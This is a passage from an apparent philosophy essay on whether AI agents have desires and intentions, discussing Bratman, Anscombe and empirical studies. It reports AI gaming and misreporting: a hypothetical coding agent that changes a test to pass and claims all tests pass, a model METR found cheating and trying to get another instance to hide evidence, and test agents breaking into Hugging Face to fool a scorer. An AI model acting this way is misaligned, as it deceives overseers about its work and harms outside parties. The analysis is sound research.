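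Everitt and colleagues ask in a caption whether models "sometimes slack off", but a low score could also mean that a model is worse at combining skills than at using them one at a time, which would be a lack of ability. Against this, the researchers found that a model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and that longer texts alone didn't explain the decline. The models date from April 2025 or earlier. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before acting, but these often invented the results of their own actions, which made them hard to test. The figures are therefore weak evidence about the agents that people use now.

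More importantly, the test measures effort towards a goal that the researchers supplied. A coding agent that did everything it could to make the test suite pass, including changing the tests, would get a perfect score for the goal in its instruction. The score wouldn't show whether the agent wanted the suite to pass as an end in itself, to please the programmer, or at all.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the related point that as a system becomes more capable, its success at a task becomes weaker evidence of its goals, because behaving helpfully is a good way to achieve many other ends. It therefore recommends examining a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. It also warns that the evidence for deliberate scheming by AI systems is still limited, often anecdotal, and hard to interpret without clear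 hypotheses and controls.

### Stable preferences

A desire should also have a fairly stable place among an agent's other desires. Economists test this by offering people choices. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should prefer tea to water. If she does, we can represent her preferences by giving each drink a number, called its utility.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues applied this method to language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They described pairs of possible outcomes, asked the models which they preferred, and fitted utilities to the answers. The fit allows for some inconsistency. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

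Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

The formula can fail to fit a model's preferences, so a good fit is informative. Suppose that a coding agent usually prefers a passing test suite to a correct program, a correct program to an informed programmer, and an informed programmer to a passing test suite. No choice of utilities fits these preferences, because the average utility of a passing test suite would have to be higher than itself. Mazeika and colleagues found that the formula fitted the preferences of more capable models better, and concluded that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense. Some of the values were disturbing, such as valuing the lives of people from some countries more than the lives of people from others.

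*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, gives reasons to distrust conclusions of this kind. It examines claims, usually based on survey answers, that language models share the values of particular cultures. The models' answers varied greatly when the format of the questions changed. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues didn't reliably predict its agreement on others, and telling a model to adopt a culture's point of view had erratic effects. The researchers warn that a narrow choice of experiments can make a model's values look much more definite than they are.

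These results are compatible, because a model can give consistent answers to questions in one format and different, equally consistent answers in another. Forcing a choice can also make a model appear to have a preference, since it has to name an outcome even if it favours neither. But the two studies support different conclusions about desire. If a model's utilities hold only for one question format, they describe how it answers questions in that format, and we shouldn't expect them to predict what it will do as an agent.

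In both studies, the models expressed their preferences by writing answers. With the coding agent, it would be better to observe what it gives up. We could offer it three ways to get the test suite to pass: one that uses up most of its remaining steps, one that hides a fault, and one that requires asking the programmer for help. We could also vary how we describe each of them. If the agent made the same trade-offs under every description, and also in projects unrelated to invoices, we would have good evidence that it has preferences and could begin to say what they are.

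## Intentions and plans

Besides preferring some outcomes to others, the coding agent wrote a plan to find the faults, repair them and run the tests again, and followed it for two of the three failing tests. Whether it intended the repairs depends on what an intention is. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intending to do something is more than wanting to do it and believing that one will.

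### What wanting and expecting leave out

A smoker who is trying to quit can want and expect to smoke without intending to. He may want a cigarette more than anything else this evening, and know himself well enough to expect that he will have smoked one by midnight. But he hasn't decided to smoke, so he doesn't buy a packet on the way home, and he may still be looking for ways to avoid smoking.

Bratman explains intentions by what they do for creatures who have little time to think and must coordinate their actions over days or years. A programmer who decides on Monday to release a new version of her program on Friday can stop comparing dates and base other decisions on that one. Her intention has four marks that a desire lacks:

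- It settles what to do. She also wanted to spend another week testing, but she is no longer choosing between the two. On Friday, unless something interferes, the intention will control what she does.
- It resists reconsideration. She doesn't reopen the question every morning, although she will if she finds a serious fault.
- It has to be consistent with her other intentions. She can want to be both at her desk and on a beach on Friday without being irrational, but she can't rationally intend both.
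- It demands means. Having decided on Friday, she has to settle in time who will write the instructions for users.

The online survey *Agents and Philosophy* describes Bratman's plans as partial, hierarchical and extended in time. The programmer can commit to Friday before working out the details, then fill them in with smaller plans that serve the larger one.

Someone who thinks that belief and desire are enough could reply that the programmer has more of them, such as a desire not to waste time on questions she has already answered. Perhaps enough of these would amount to an intention. They would still have to produce the same four marks, so both sides would look for the same pattern in a generative agent.

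Philosophers often divide intentions into those for the future, which guide planning, and those for the present, which guide movement. Brozzo (2021), in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present*, argues that intentions for the present may be superfluous, because intentions for the future can do both jobs. If she is right, we may not need to place a generative agent's intentions for the future in its notes file and its intentions for the present in the model's activations. We should expect a real plan to repair the invoice fault to keep guiding the agent while it edits the code.

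### Programs with a list of intentions

Bratman's theory directly inspired the belief-desire-intention programs described earlier, which Rao and Georgeff formalised in 1995. A typical program repeatedly updates its beliefs, works out which goals it could now pursue, discards those that conflict with its existing intentions, adopts one of the rest along with a plan for achieving it, and carries out the next step.

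A delivery robot that intends to take a parcel to room 12 by noon can reject a request to be in another building at that time without comparing the two errands from scratch. Its designer also has to decide when it should drop an intention. If it keeps every intention until it succeeds, it may push against a locked door all day. Reconsidering at every step may keep it from ever reaching the room.

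In such a program, an item on the list of intentions has an effect because the rest of the program uses it to filter options and executes it. The same words in a text file would do nothing. A generative agent's notes file is somewhere in between. The scaffold puts the notes into the text that the model continues, but doesn't normally stop the model from requesting a step that conflicts with them. The file is therefore part of an intention only if the agent treats its contents as settled. We could test this by changing "repair the faults" to "report the faults" between two steps and seeing whether the agent stops editing.

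Writers on these systems also disagree about whether an intention is a commitment to a goal or to a particular plan for reaching it. The coding agent may have been committed throughout to getting the test suite to pass, but committed to fixing the bugs only while that seemed to be the way to do it.

### The gap between belief and action

If intention is a separate step between an agent's beliefs and desires and its actions, an agent could have suitable beliefs and preferences and still not act on them. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, find its way through a nine-by-nine maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step the model saw the whole maze and whether it had the key, reasoned in writing, and chose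 to go left, right, up or down. The researchers recorded 200 attempts containing 3,194 decisions.

The model's input never included its earlier moves, so it could not carry a plan from one step to the next. The experiment could detect at most an intention about a single move.

The researchers used probes to estimate where the model took itself to be, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. To estimate its preferences, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers values from choices. They assumed that each state of the maze had a value and that the model chose a move with a probability proportional to e^*v*, where *v* is the value of the state the move leads to. They then looked for the values that best fitted the model's choices.

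The regret of a move is the value of the best available move minus the value of the move the agent made. An agent may not know where it is, so the researchers averaged the regret over the positions that the probes considered possible. Here is a simplified example with two moves and two equally likely squares:

| | Move up | Move right |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the first square | 5 | 1 |
| Value in the second square | 3 | 4 |
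| Average | 4 | 2.5 |

Suppose the agent moves right, for an average of 2.5. If it had known its square, it would have moved up from the first and right from the second, for an average of 4.5. Its expected regret is 4.5 − 2.5, or 2. The belief-action gap, *R*, is 1.5 of this, because given what the agent believed, moving up would have averaged 4. The remaining 0.5 is the value of perfect information, *I*, which the agent could have gained by finding out where it was before it chose (4.5 against 4).

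Okcu and colleagues calculated these quantities twice, first by making the model choose without any reasoning, and then for the moves it made after reasoning:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret (*R* + *I*) | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap (*R*) | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information (*I*) | 0.214 | 0.314 |

The gap shrank by over 40 per cent, although the decoded beliefs became less certain. The researchers conclude that reasoning can bring a model's actions into line with its beliefs without giving it a more precise idea of where it is.

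This conclusion calls for caution because the location probes may give a poor picture of what the model believed. On positions that were new to them, the probes were right 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and only 13.1 per cent afterwards. Guessing would give about 2.6 per cent, so they detected something. But the later probes read the last three tokens of the reasoning, when the model may have been representing its next move more than its position and could still use the maze in its text.

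The estimates of value are also rough. They correctly predicted 29.2 per cent of new choices before reasoning and 45.2 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four moves. Because the estimates were wrong more than half the time in both conditions, we can't be confident that a move that conflicts with them also conflicts with the agent's preferences. The researchers fitted the values separately for each condition, so part of the change in *R* may come from the change in values.

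A flatter belief alone can also shrink *R*. Suppose the agent in the example moves right twice, and the probes assign probability 1 to the first square on the first move and to the second square on the second. *R* is 4 and then 0, which averages 2. If the probes instead assign probability 0.5 to each square both times, *R* is 1.5 and *I* is 0.5 for each move. The average *R* has fallen by a quarter, although the agent has the same values and makes the same moves.

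In that example, the uncertainty moves regret from *R* to *I* and leaves the total unchanged. In the study, *R* fell by 0.199 and the total by 0.099, so this effect could account for about half of the fall in *R*. On positions new to the probes, *R* fell by 0.117 and the total by only 0.030, so it could account for about three quarters. These estimates are rough, because uncertainty about real positions can also change the total. A better check would be to make the earlier beliefs artificially as uncertain as the later ones and recalculate *R*. Okcu and colleagues report no such control, so their figures don't establish that reasoning made the model more faithful to its beliefs.

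### When the model settles on a move

The same study also measured when the model settled on a move. For 1,276 decisions, the researchers interrupted the written reasoning at up to 80 points and made the model choose immediately. They defined the commitment point as the earliest point after which the model's preferred move never changed. The median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning. On average, the model had changed its preference six times before then.

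In 753 of these decisions, the researchers could also identify a sentence in which the model stated its final choice. The preference had stabilised before that sentence in 99.87 per cent of cases, with a median lead of 523 tokens. So the model usually favoured its final move long before it wrote that it had chosen it. (Whether the written reasoning shows why it chose that move is a separate question.)

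This looks like the first of Bratman's marks, but "commitment" is too strong a word for it. Every decision has a commitment point by this definition, even if it is only the last point the researchers checked. A diner who keeps changing his order at random until the waiter arrives also has a last change of mind, though nothing made him stick to it. Bratman's second mark requires a settled choice to resist reconsideration, so we need to know what happens when somebody tries to change it.

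In one experiment, the researchers tried to change the model's choice by interrupting its reasoning and adding a statement in its voice that it had checked the maze again and that its second choice was correct. They looked at cases in which the model had originally made a different final move. When that move had a probability below 0.7, the model always switched to the suggested one. Even when the probability was at least 0.95, it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6 per cent.

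A preference that usually gives way to one unsupported sentence is not very stable. But the sentence was worded as the result of a fresh check, and the model had to answer before it could look at the maze again. A person who seemed to remember just checking a map might also change direction. A fairer test would let the model continue reasoning after the false sentence and measure whether it returned to its earlier choice.

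The researchers also transplanted reasoning between decisions. They combined the maze from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move, then made the model choose. It gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the borrowed reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made in that maze. This was true even when they borrowed only the first tenth of the reasoning.

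The written reasoning therefore influences the choice, but the transplant may not have transferred an intention. Before the commitment point, 68 per cent of the sentences described the maze, so the transplanted reasoning could have given the model false information about its position. The model could then have chosen a move that made sense for the position described.

Controlling the choice through the activations was harder. From the activations at one place in the model, the researchers could predict fairly well how decided it was. But when they pushed those activations towards a particular move, the model chose it in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than when they pushed in a random direction. Replacing all the activations there with those from another decision redirected at most 20.8 per cent of choices. The intention might be elsewhere in the model or take a form that these edits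 couldn't change.

Another result fits Bratman's distinction between deciding and believing. The researchers asked the model about the walls around it, the key and the door as its preferred move changed. At least one answer switched between correct and incorrect in only 14 of 682 such changes. The model's preferred move usually changed without a change in its answers about these facts. Its estimate of which route was shortest may still have changed, but none of the questions covered that.

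### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A rhyme is a better test of planning because it comes at the end of a line, after the model has had to choose other words. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a Claude model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, discusses the study on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast (*#26 Iwan Williams*).

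The researchers found a representation of "rabbit" in the model's activations before the model had written any of the second line. Activating this representation made "rabbit" a likely ending, and suppressing it made that ending unlikely. The representation also influenced the words leading up to the ending, so the model seems to have been writing towards a word it had already selected, rather than finding a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

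We shouldn't infer that a model intends to write every word it represents. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers told models either to think about a word or not to think about it. The models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it, but most still represented it when told not to. In newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, the representation had faded by the final layer, which suggests that they were not about to write the word. People can also have a word in mind while taking care not to say it.

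The model's representation of "rabbit" is a better candidate for an intention because changing it changes what the model writes. Williams also considers a second candidate, from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. If a prompt contains pairs such as "rich, poor" and "young, old", the model forms a compact representation of the task of finding opposites. When researchers insert this representation while the model is reading only the word "common", the model answers "rare".

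Williams compares both candidates with five features of human intentions:

- They direct behaviour towards a goal, whereas beliefs describe how things are.
- They can concern the next second or next year.
- They can be as specific as a dance step or as vague as getting a well-paid job.
- They involve commitment, which includes choosing among incompatible options and sticking to the choice.
- They guide further planning, for instance about means.

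The last two features cover Bratman's four marks, and Williams credits Bratman for much of this part. Williams's verdict, in the abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, is "mixed". The evidence of planning is fairly strong for the rhyme, since a representation of the need to rhyme seems to activate suitable words, which then affect the rest of the line. There is some evidence that both candidates direct behaviour, but it is less clear that training selected them to do so.

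The case for attributing intentions to the model is weakest on commitment. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview, Williams explains that the model represents other possible endings, such as "habit", alongside "rabbit", and that several of them influence the line. The software then picks each word partly at random, so another attempt might end differently. He concludes that the model is biased towards an ending but not committed to it.

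I find the randomness the less convincing half of this argument. Someone who can't choose between two restaurants can toss a coin and then intend to go to the one that wins. If she books a table there and stops considering the other, she has committed herself, even though the coin might have landed differently. Similarly, a word picked at random becomes part of the text and limits what the model can write next. After "his hunger was like a starving", the line can sensibly end with "rabbit" but not "habit". The choice may become settled as the model writes the line, partly in the activations and partly in the text. Researchers could test this by checking whether the other endings stop influencing the line as it goes on, and whether the model adjusts the line to keep its chosen ending when someone inserts an awkward word.

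Another worry is that the model may only be representing what a poet would intend. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model can infer the goals of a text's likely writer, and that these inferred goals can shape its continuation as a writer's own intentions would. This makes it less clear whether the intention we have found is the model's or the imagined writer's. But if the inferred goal settles what the model writes next and guides its choice of means, it already functions much like an intention.

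Some researchers use "intention" much more loosely. *Intention Collapse* (2026) uses it for the model's whole internal state before it produces any text. Most of that state is lost when it becomes a single string of words. A model has such a state before every output, including outputs it has not planned at all. The state also contains everything the model has inferred about its prompt, so this definition can't help us separate intentions from beliefs.

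*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that attempts to match internal features with beliefs, desires or intentions are too fragile to answer the questions that matter. This objection is reasonable when the evidence is a single rhyme. An intention should also be evident in what an agent does over many steps, especially when something tempts it to do otherwise.

### Keeping to a goal over a long task

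*Agents and Philosophy* suggests that current language models do not meet Bratman's standard because they tend to revise plans opportunistically instead of keeping to stable commitments. Research on goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time, tests the stability of their commitments more directly.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of investments at an imaginary firm. The instructions gave the agent a goal, such as reducing the emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received emails and news stories that pressed it to pursue profit instead. The researchers measured drift from the goal by comparing the share of available money the agent invested according to that goal with and without this pressure. If the share fell from 80 to 60 per cent, the drift score was 0.2.

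All four models drifted to some extent. When the instructions simply stated that their goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. They drifted much less when the instructions added that profit was their only goal. In a harder version, the agent had to make money for a number of steps and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, although it sometimes failed to sell a few of the wrong ones.

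Bratman's programmer may reconsider her plan if she has a good reason, so not every change of this kind is a failure of intention. The most effective messages were arguments that the agent could do some good by changing course, for example by helping pension funds. A human fund manager who gave in to such an email might have reconsidered her goal, even if her employer would have preferred her not to.

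But some of the drift seems to have had nothing to do with reasons. When Arike and colleagues replaced the agents' earlier replies with random strings, the agents drifted more as the number of these replies grew. They generally drifted much less when the researchers replaced the whole first phase with one message of the same length. This suggests the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier replies, although the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

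Copying can also make an agent look more committed than it is. An agent that invests correctly at the first step can keep doing so by repeating itself, without treating its goal as settled. A change of goal is therefore a better test. Someone who intends to save money until June and then travel has to do something new in June, and her plan is the only thing that would lead her to do it.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, and gave them its full record. Several of the models that had resisted the pressure continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted across the versions of the experiment.

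Some models identified the correct goal but pursued it only partly. In one experiment, they spent new money on profitable shares, as instructed, but kept the environmentally friendly ones that they should have sold. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift, but by Bratman's criteria it looks more like a failure to adopt the means to their goal, because the models still had the goal and skipped a step that their instructions required.

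In another experiment, the researchers changed the goal in the standing instructions from profit to low emissions halfway through. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude that reasoned before acting usually switched. In Bratman's sense, an agent with a stable intention ignores irrelevant pressure but responds to relevant changes, and these models were not equally good at both. Pursuing profit after the goal changed doesn't count as stability in this sense, since an employee who ignores new orders because she has always followed the old ones is acting out of habit.

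### The coding agent's plan

The coding agent's plan to repair the faults led it to choose means of doing so. It looked for the functions that produced the wrong results, changed two of them and ran the tests again. It also seems to have settled what to do, since it started on the repairs instead of asking whether to report the failures. We could confirm that the plan had this effect by editing the notes file.

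The agent may have intended the third repair even though it gave up on it. It made several attempts first, and sensible people also abandon plans that aren't working. But we expect a person who reconsiders a plan to have a reason and to adjust their other plans accordingly. If the agent had written in its notes that it couldn't find the rounding fault and would change the test instead, this would look like reconsideration. A change without any such adjustment looks more like drift.

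The edit also fits badly with the original plan. Once the test's expected value is 107.09, the test no longer alerts anyone to the fault. A programmer who changed the test but still intended to repair the code would leave herself a reminder. The agent left none and reported that all tests pass. Unless it had come to think 107.10 was a mistake, it either had stopped intending to repair the fault or was acting against that intention.

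The goal of a passing suite fits Bratman's marks better. It explains the agent's choice of means throughout, including the edit, and the agent kept it when the repairs failed. So the agent more plausibly intended to make the suite pass than to repair every fault, though whether it also intended to hide a fault depends on how we describe the edit. We could learn more by giving the agent permission to change the test at the start. If it changed the test immediately, the plan to repair the faults probably never had much influence on what it did. If it tried to repair the code first and changed the test only when it got stuck, the plan had at least some of the stability of an intention.

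## What an agent is doing, and under which description

The coding agent made one change to the test. If 107.10 was the right figure, that change both made the suite pass and hid a fault, so whether the agent meant to do it may depend on how we describe it.

### The man at the pump

Elizabeth Anscombe's example in *Intention* (1957) is a man pumping water. He moves his arm up and down, which operates the pump. The pump fills the tank that supplies a house with drinking water. Somebody has poisoned the source, so the man is also poisoning the people in the house. Meanwhile he is casting a shadow on some rocks and making the pump click in a rhythm.

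Anscombe sorts these descriptions by asking the man "Why are you doing that?", where "why" means "for what reason". He can say that he is moving his arm to operate the pump and operating the pump to fill the tank. If he is in on the plot, he can add that he is filling the tank to poison the household. But if we ask why he is clicking out that rhythm, he will say he didn't know he was, so he isn't doing it intentionally.

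Davidson's woman who turns on the light and alerts a burglar is a similar case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Joel Feinberg's name for what happens here, the "accordion effect". The consequences of an intentional act supply further descriptions of it, so we can squeeze the act down to the flip of a switch or stretch it out to the alarm of a burglar. Davidson concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature". The coding agent's edit stretches in the same way. The agent:

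- wrote a request in the scaffold's format;
- changed a number in a file, and with it the file's date;
- made the third test pass, and so the whole suite;
- removed the only warning of a rounding fault;
- left the programmer with a false picture of the program.

The model can count as having done all of these things even though the scaffold carried out everything after the first, just as the woman did more than move her finger even though the wiring did the rest.

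To find out which descriptions the agent intended, it is more useful to consider what it would have done in different circumstances than to ask it Anscombe's question, "Why?" Its answer won't settle this, because a model can make up a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the edit.

### Means, side effects and cheating

Anscombe's man might know about the poison without intending to poison anyone. Suppose pumping is his usual job, and he says that he didn't care about the poison and only wanted his pay. Anscombe accepts that he was filling the tank intentionally, but poisoning the household knowingly and not intentionally. He couldn't say that he didn't care about the poison if the poisoner had hired him to pump the poisoned water, because delivering it would then be his means of getting paid.

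*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler example. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. The fire is his means, the insurance money is his end, and the loss of the car is a side effect. Bob would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were certain to get the money anyway.

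Bob is still to blame for the car. Lawyers distinguish direct intent, which covers what a person is after, from indirect intent, which also covers the almost certain side effects. Ward and colleagues take an example from the legal literature, in which someone puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it. He indirectly intends the passengers' deaths, even though they don't help him get the money.

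The coding agent changed the expected total as a means of making the test suite pass. Hiding the fault was also a means if the agent wanted the programmer to accept the job as finished, because the programmer was more likely to accept it without knowing about the fault. It was not a means if the agent only wanted the suite to pass, since that didn't depend on what the programmer knew.

Cheating is harder to classify. A student who copies from her neighbour wants the marks, and the fact that copying is against the rules doesn't help her get them. She would still copy if the examiner allowed it. By the test we applied to Bob, almost nobody who cheats intends to break the rules. We still say she cheated on purpose, because she copied on purpose and knew the rules forbade it. If she also hid her notes under the desk, she did intend to keep the examiner from seeing them.

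So the agent may have been both making the tests pass and cheating. It intended to make them pass. It cheated if the edit broke a rule of the task. The instruction didn't forbid changing the tests, though most programmers would take that rule for granted. The agent cheated knowingly only if it recognised that the edit broke the rule. To investigate this, we could add "do not change the tests" to the instruction and run the agent again. If the edits stopped, it had probably not been applying the rule before. If they continued and the agent began to disguise them, it would be hard to believe that it didn't know they broke the rule.

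### Getting what one wants by accident

An agent can also want a result and cause it without bringing it about intentionally. Davidson imagined a man who tries to kill his enemy by shooting him. He misses by a mile, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. Few people would say that the man killed his enemy intentionally. Unlike the climber whose nerves loosen his grip on the rope, the gunman did act, but his shot caused the death in a way he hadn't planned.

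Both kinds of accident could happen to a coding agent. Suppose its attempt to repair the rounding function crashes the test program, which therefore reports no failures. The agent wanted the suite to pass and caused it to pass, but only by luck, like the gunman. Or suppose the agent considers changing the expected total and decides against it, but then writes 107.09 anyway while tidying the test file, because that number has just appeared a dozen times in its text. As with the climber, thinking about the act helped to cause it, though the agent never chose to do it.

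The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the main ways philosophers have proposed to exclude such cases. Some require the result to come about roughly as the agent planned, which excludes the pigs. Others require the movement to be sensitive to what the situation demands. Someone letting go on purpose would have adjusted if the rope had been stickier, but the climber's grip would have loosened in the same way. Harry Frankfurt required the agent to be guiding the act while it is happening.

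We can use sensitivity to check whether the number in the test was a slip. We could have the program produce 107.08 but fill the log with mentions of 107.09. An agent trying to make the test pass will write 107.08, while one merely repeating a familiar number will write 107.09. The agent in our story also reran the suite after its edit, as we would expect if it was guiding what it did.

### A definition of intention that can be tested

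Ward and colleagues turned the question about Bob's insurance into a general definition. Suppose another action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome as the agent's action. If that other action would then be just as good for the agent, the agent intended to cause the outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them.

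In symbols, let π be the policy the agent follows, meaning its rule for choosing what to do, and let π′ be another policy it could have followed. *U* is what the agent values, and E stands for the expected value. The agent intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome belongs to some set *Y* for which

E_π[Σ*U*] ≤ E_π′[Σ*U*, with *Y* fixed as it would be under π in circumstances *W*],

and no smaller *Y* or *W* would do. The left side is what the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if it got the outcomes in *Y* regardless. The requirement that nothing smaller would do keeps side effects out of *Y*. It also keeps lucky circumstances out of *W*, such as those in which a spy's signal never arrives and the enemy submarine happens to sail into the minefield by itself.

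Suppose two agents can each either change the test or report that it fails. The first values a passing suite at 10 and the programmer's knowing about the fault at 4. The second values a satisfied programmer at 10, which requires that the suite passes and the programmer doesn't learn of the fault. It also values having sent an honest message at 4, whether or not anyone reads it.

| | First agent | Second agent |
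|---|---|---|
| Change the test | 10 | 10 |
| Report the failure | 4 | 4 |
| Report, with the suite certain to pass | 14 | 4 |
| Report, with the programmer certain not to learn of the fault | 0 | 4 |
| Report, with both certain | 10 | 14 |

Both agents change the test, since 10 is more than 4. For the first agent, a guarantee that the suite will pass is enough to make reporting at least as good as the edit, so it intended the suite to pass. It doesn't also need a guarantee that the fault will stay hidden, so hiding the fault was a side effect. For the second agent, reporting is at least as good as the edit only if both outcomes are guaranteed. It therefore intended both, and hiding the fault was part of its reason for the edit.

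To apply this definition directly, we would need to know what the agent values and believes. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, which says that an agent intended an outcome if it changes its behaviour once the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that does what is best for it in all circumstances and never changes course unless it gains by doing so. In the example, we could tell both agents that the system will skip the invoice test, so the suite will pass whatever they do. The first agent would then report the fault, while the second would still hide it.

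They apply the behavioural version to an agent that other researchers had trained on the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, did change course.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user suggested a banana but continued when the user suggested an apple. In another exchange, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 had intended the user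 to get help.

A third case was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added a sentence naming the explosive and saying "I already know how to make" it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the new sentence may have changed its priorities from being helpful to being harmless. The added sentence was supposed to guarantee an outcome without changing anything else, and it is hard to be sure that any sentence given to a language model does only that.

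The test also counts some accidents caused by nerves as intentional. If the man on the rope were certain to fall anyway, the climber would have nothing to be nervous about and would keep his grip. Guaranteeing the outcome changes his behaviour, so the test counts the fall as intended. Ward and colleagues discuss a similar case. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car from nerves, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. They say Louis didn't kill his uncle intentionally because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. But the killing would still have been an accident if he had recognised his uncle a moment before losing control. The definition assumes that the agent made a decision, so it works best with a check for sensitivity, such as the one with 107.08.

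A thermostat passes the behavioural test too, since it stops heating a room that is already warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it suits a system better the more closely the system resembles a rational agent. This answer will satisfy an interpretationist but not a representationalist.

### How a description changes a score

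People who test AI systems have to decide how to describe an agent's actions before they can score them. METR, a nonprofit research group, measures an agent's "50% time horizon". According to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), this is the time a person would need for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the agent can run.

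In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
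| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. On the highest of the three figures, the model could do nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement, and thinks for other reasons that the model is not far more capable than its rivals.

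Uncertainty about what the model did doesn't explain why the figures differ. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. An act can fit this definition even if the agent didn't know it was breaking a rule, just as the man at the pump can click out a rhythm without noticing. METR can therefore identify cheating without working out what the model intended.

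Each way of scoring a cheating run has a drawback. Counting it as a failure treats the model as unable to do the task, when it may only have taken an easier route. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out such runs, which seems fair, meant that METR had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and this is why the interval around the 71-hour estimate is so wide.

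Intention matters more when we want to predict what the model will do next. If it broke rules because it misunderstood them, clearer instructions should help, and METR thinks the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. But METR also mentions incidents, reported by OpenAI, in which the model tried to get another instance to hide evidence of misbehaviour. That is hard to explain as a misunderstanding, because an agent that sees nothing wrong with its conduct has no reason to hide it.

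### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software, and an automatic scorer determined whether it had passed. In OpenAI's first account, as Fortune (2026) reported it, the models had correctly worked out that Hugging Face held the solutions. This suggested that their motive was to copy the answers.

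Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 records of runs, including the agents' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main motive seems to have been to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers.

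Part of the evidence is that many agents were already confident their task was impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness. An agent that believes its own target is one of these has little reason to look for a genuine solution.

The agents had also worked out how to produce the answer the scorer asked for. They held it back because they believed the scorer would read the record of the run and disqualify any answer obtained in the wrong way. This is close to a natural version of Ward and colleagues' test. The agents kept working after they had the answer, so they can't have been aiming merely to have it.

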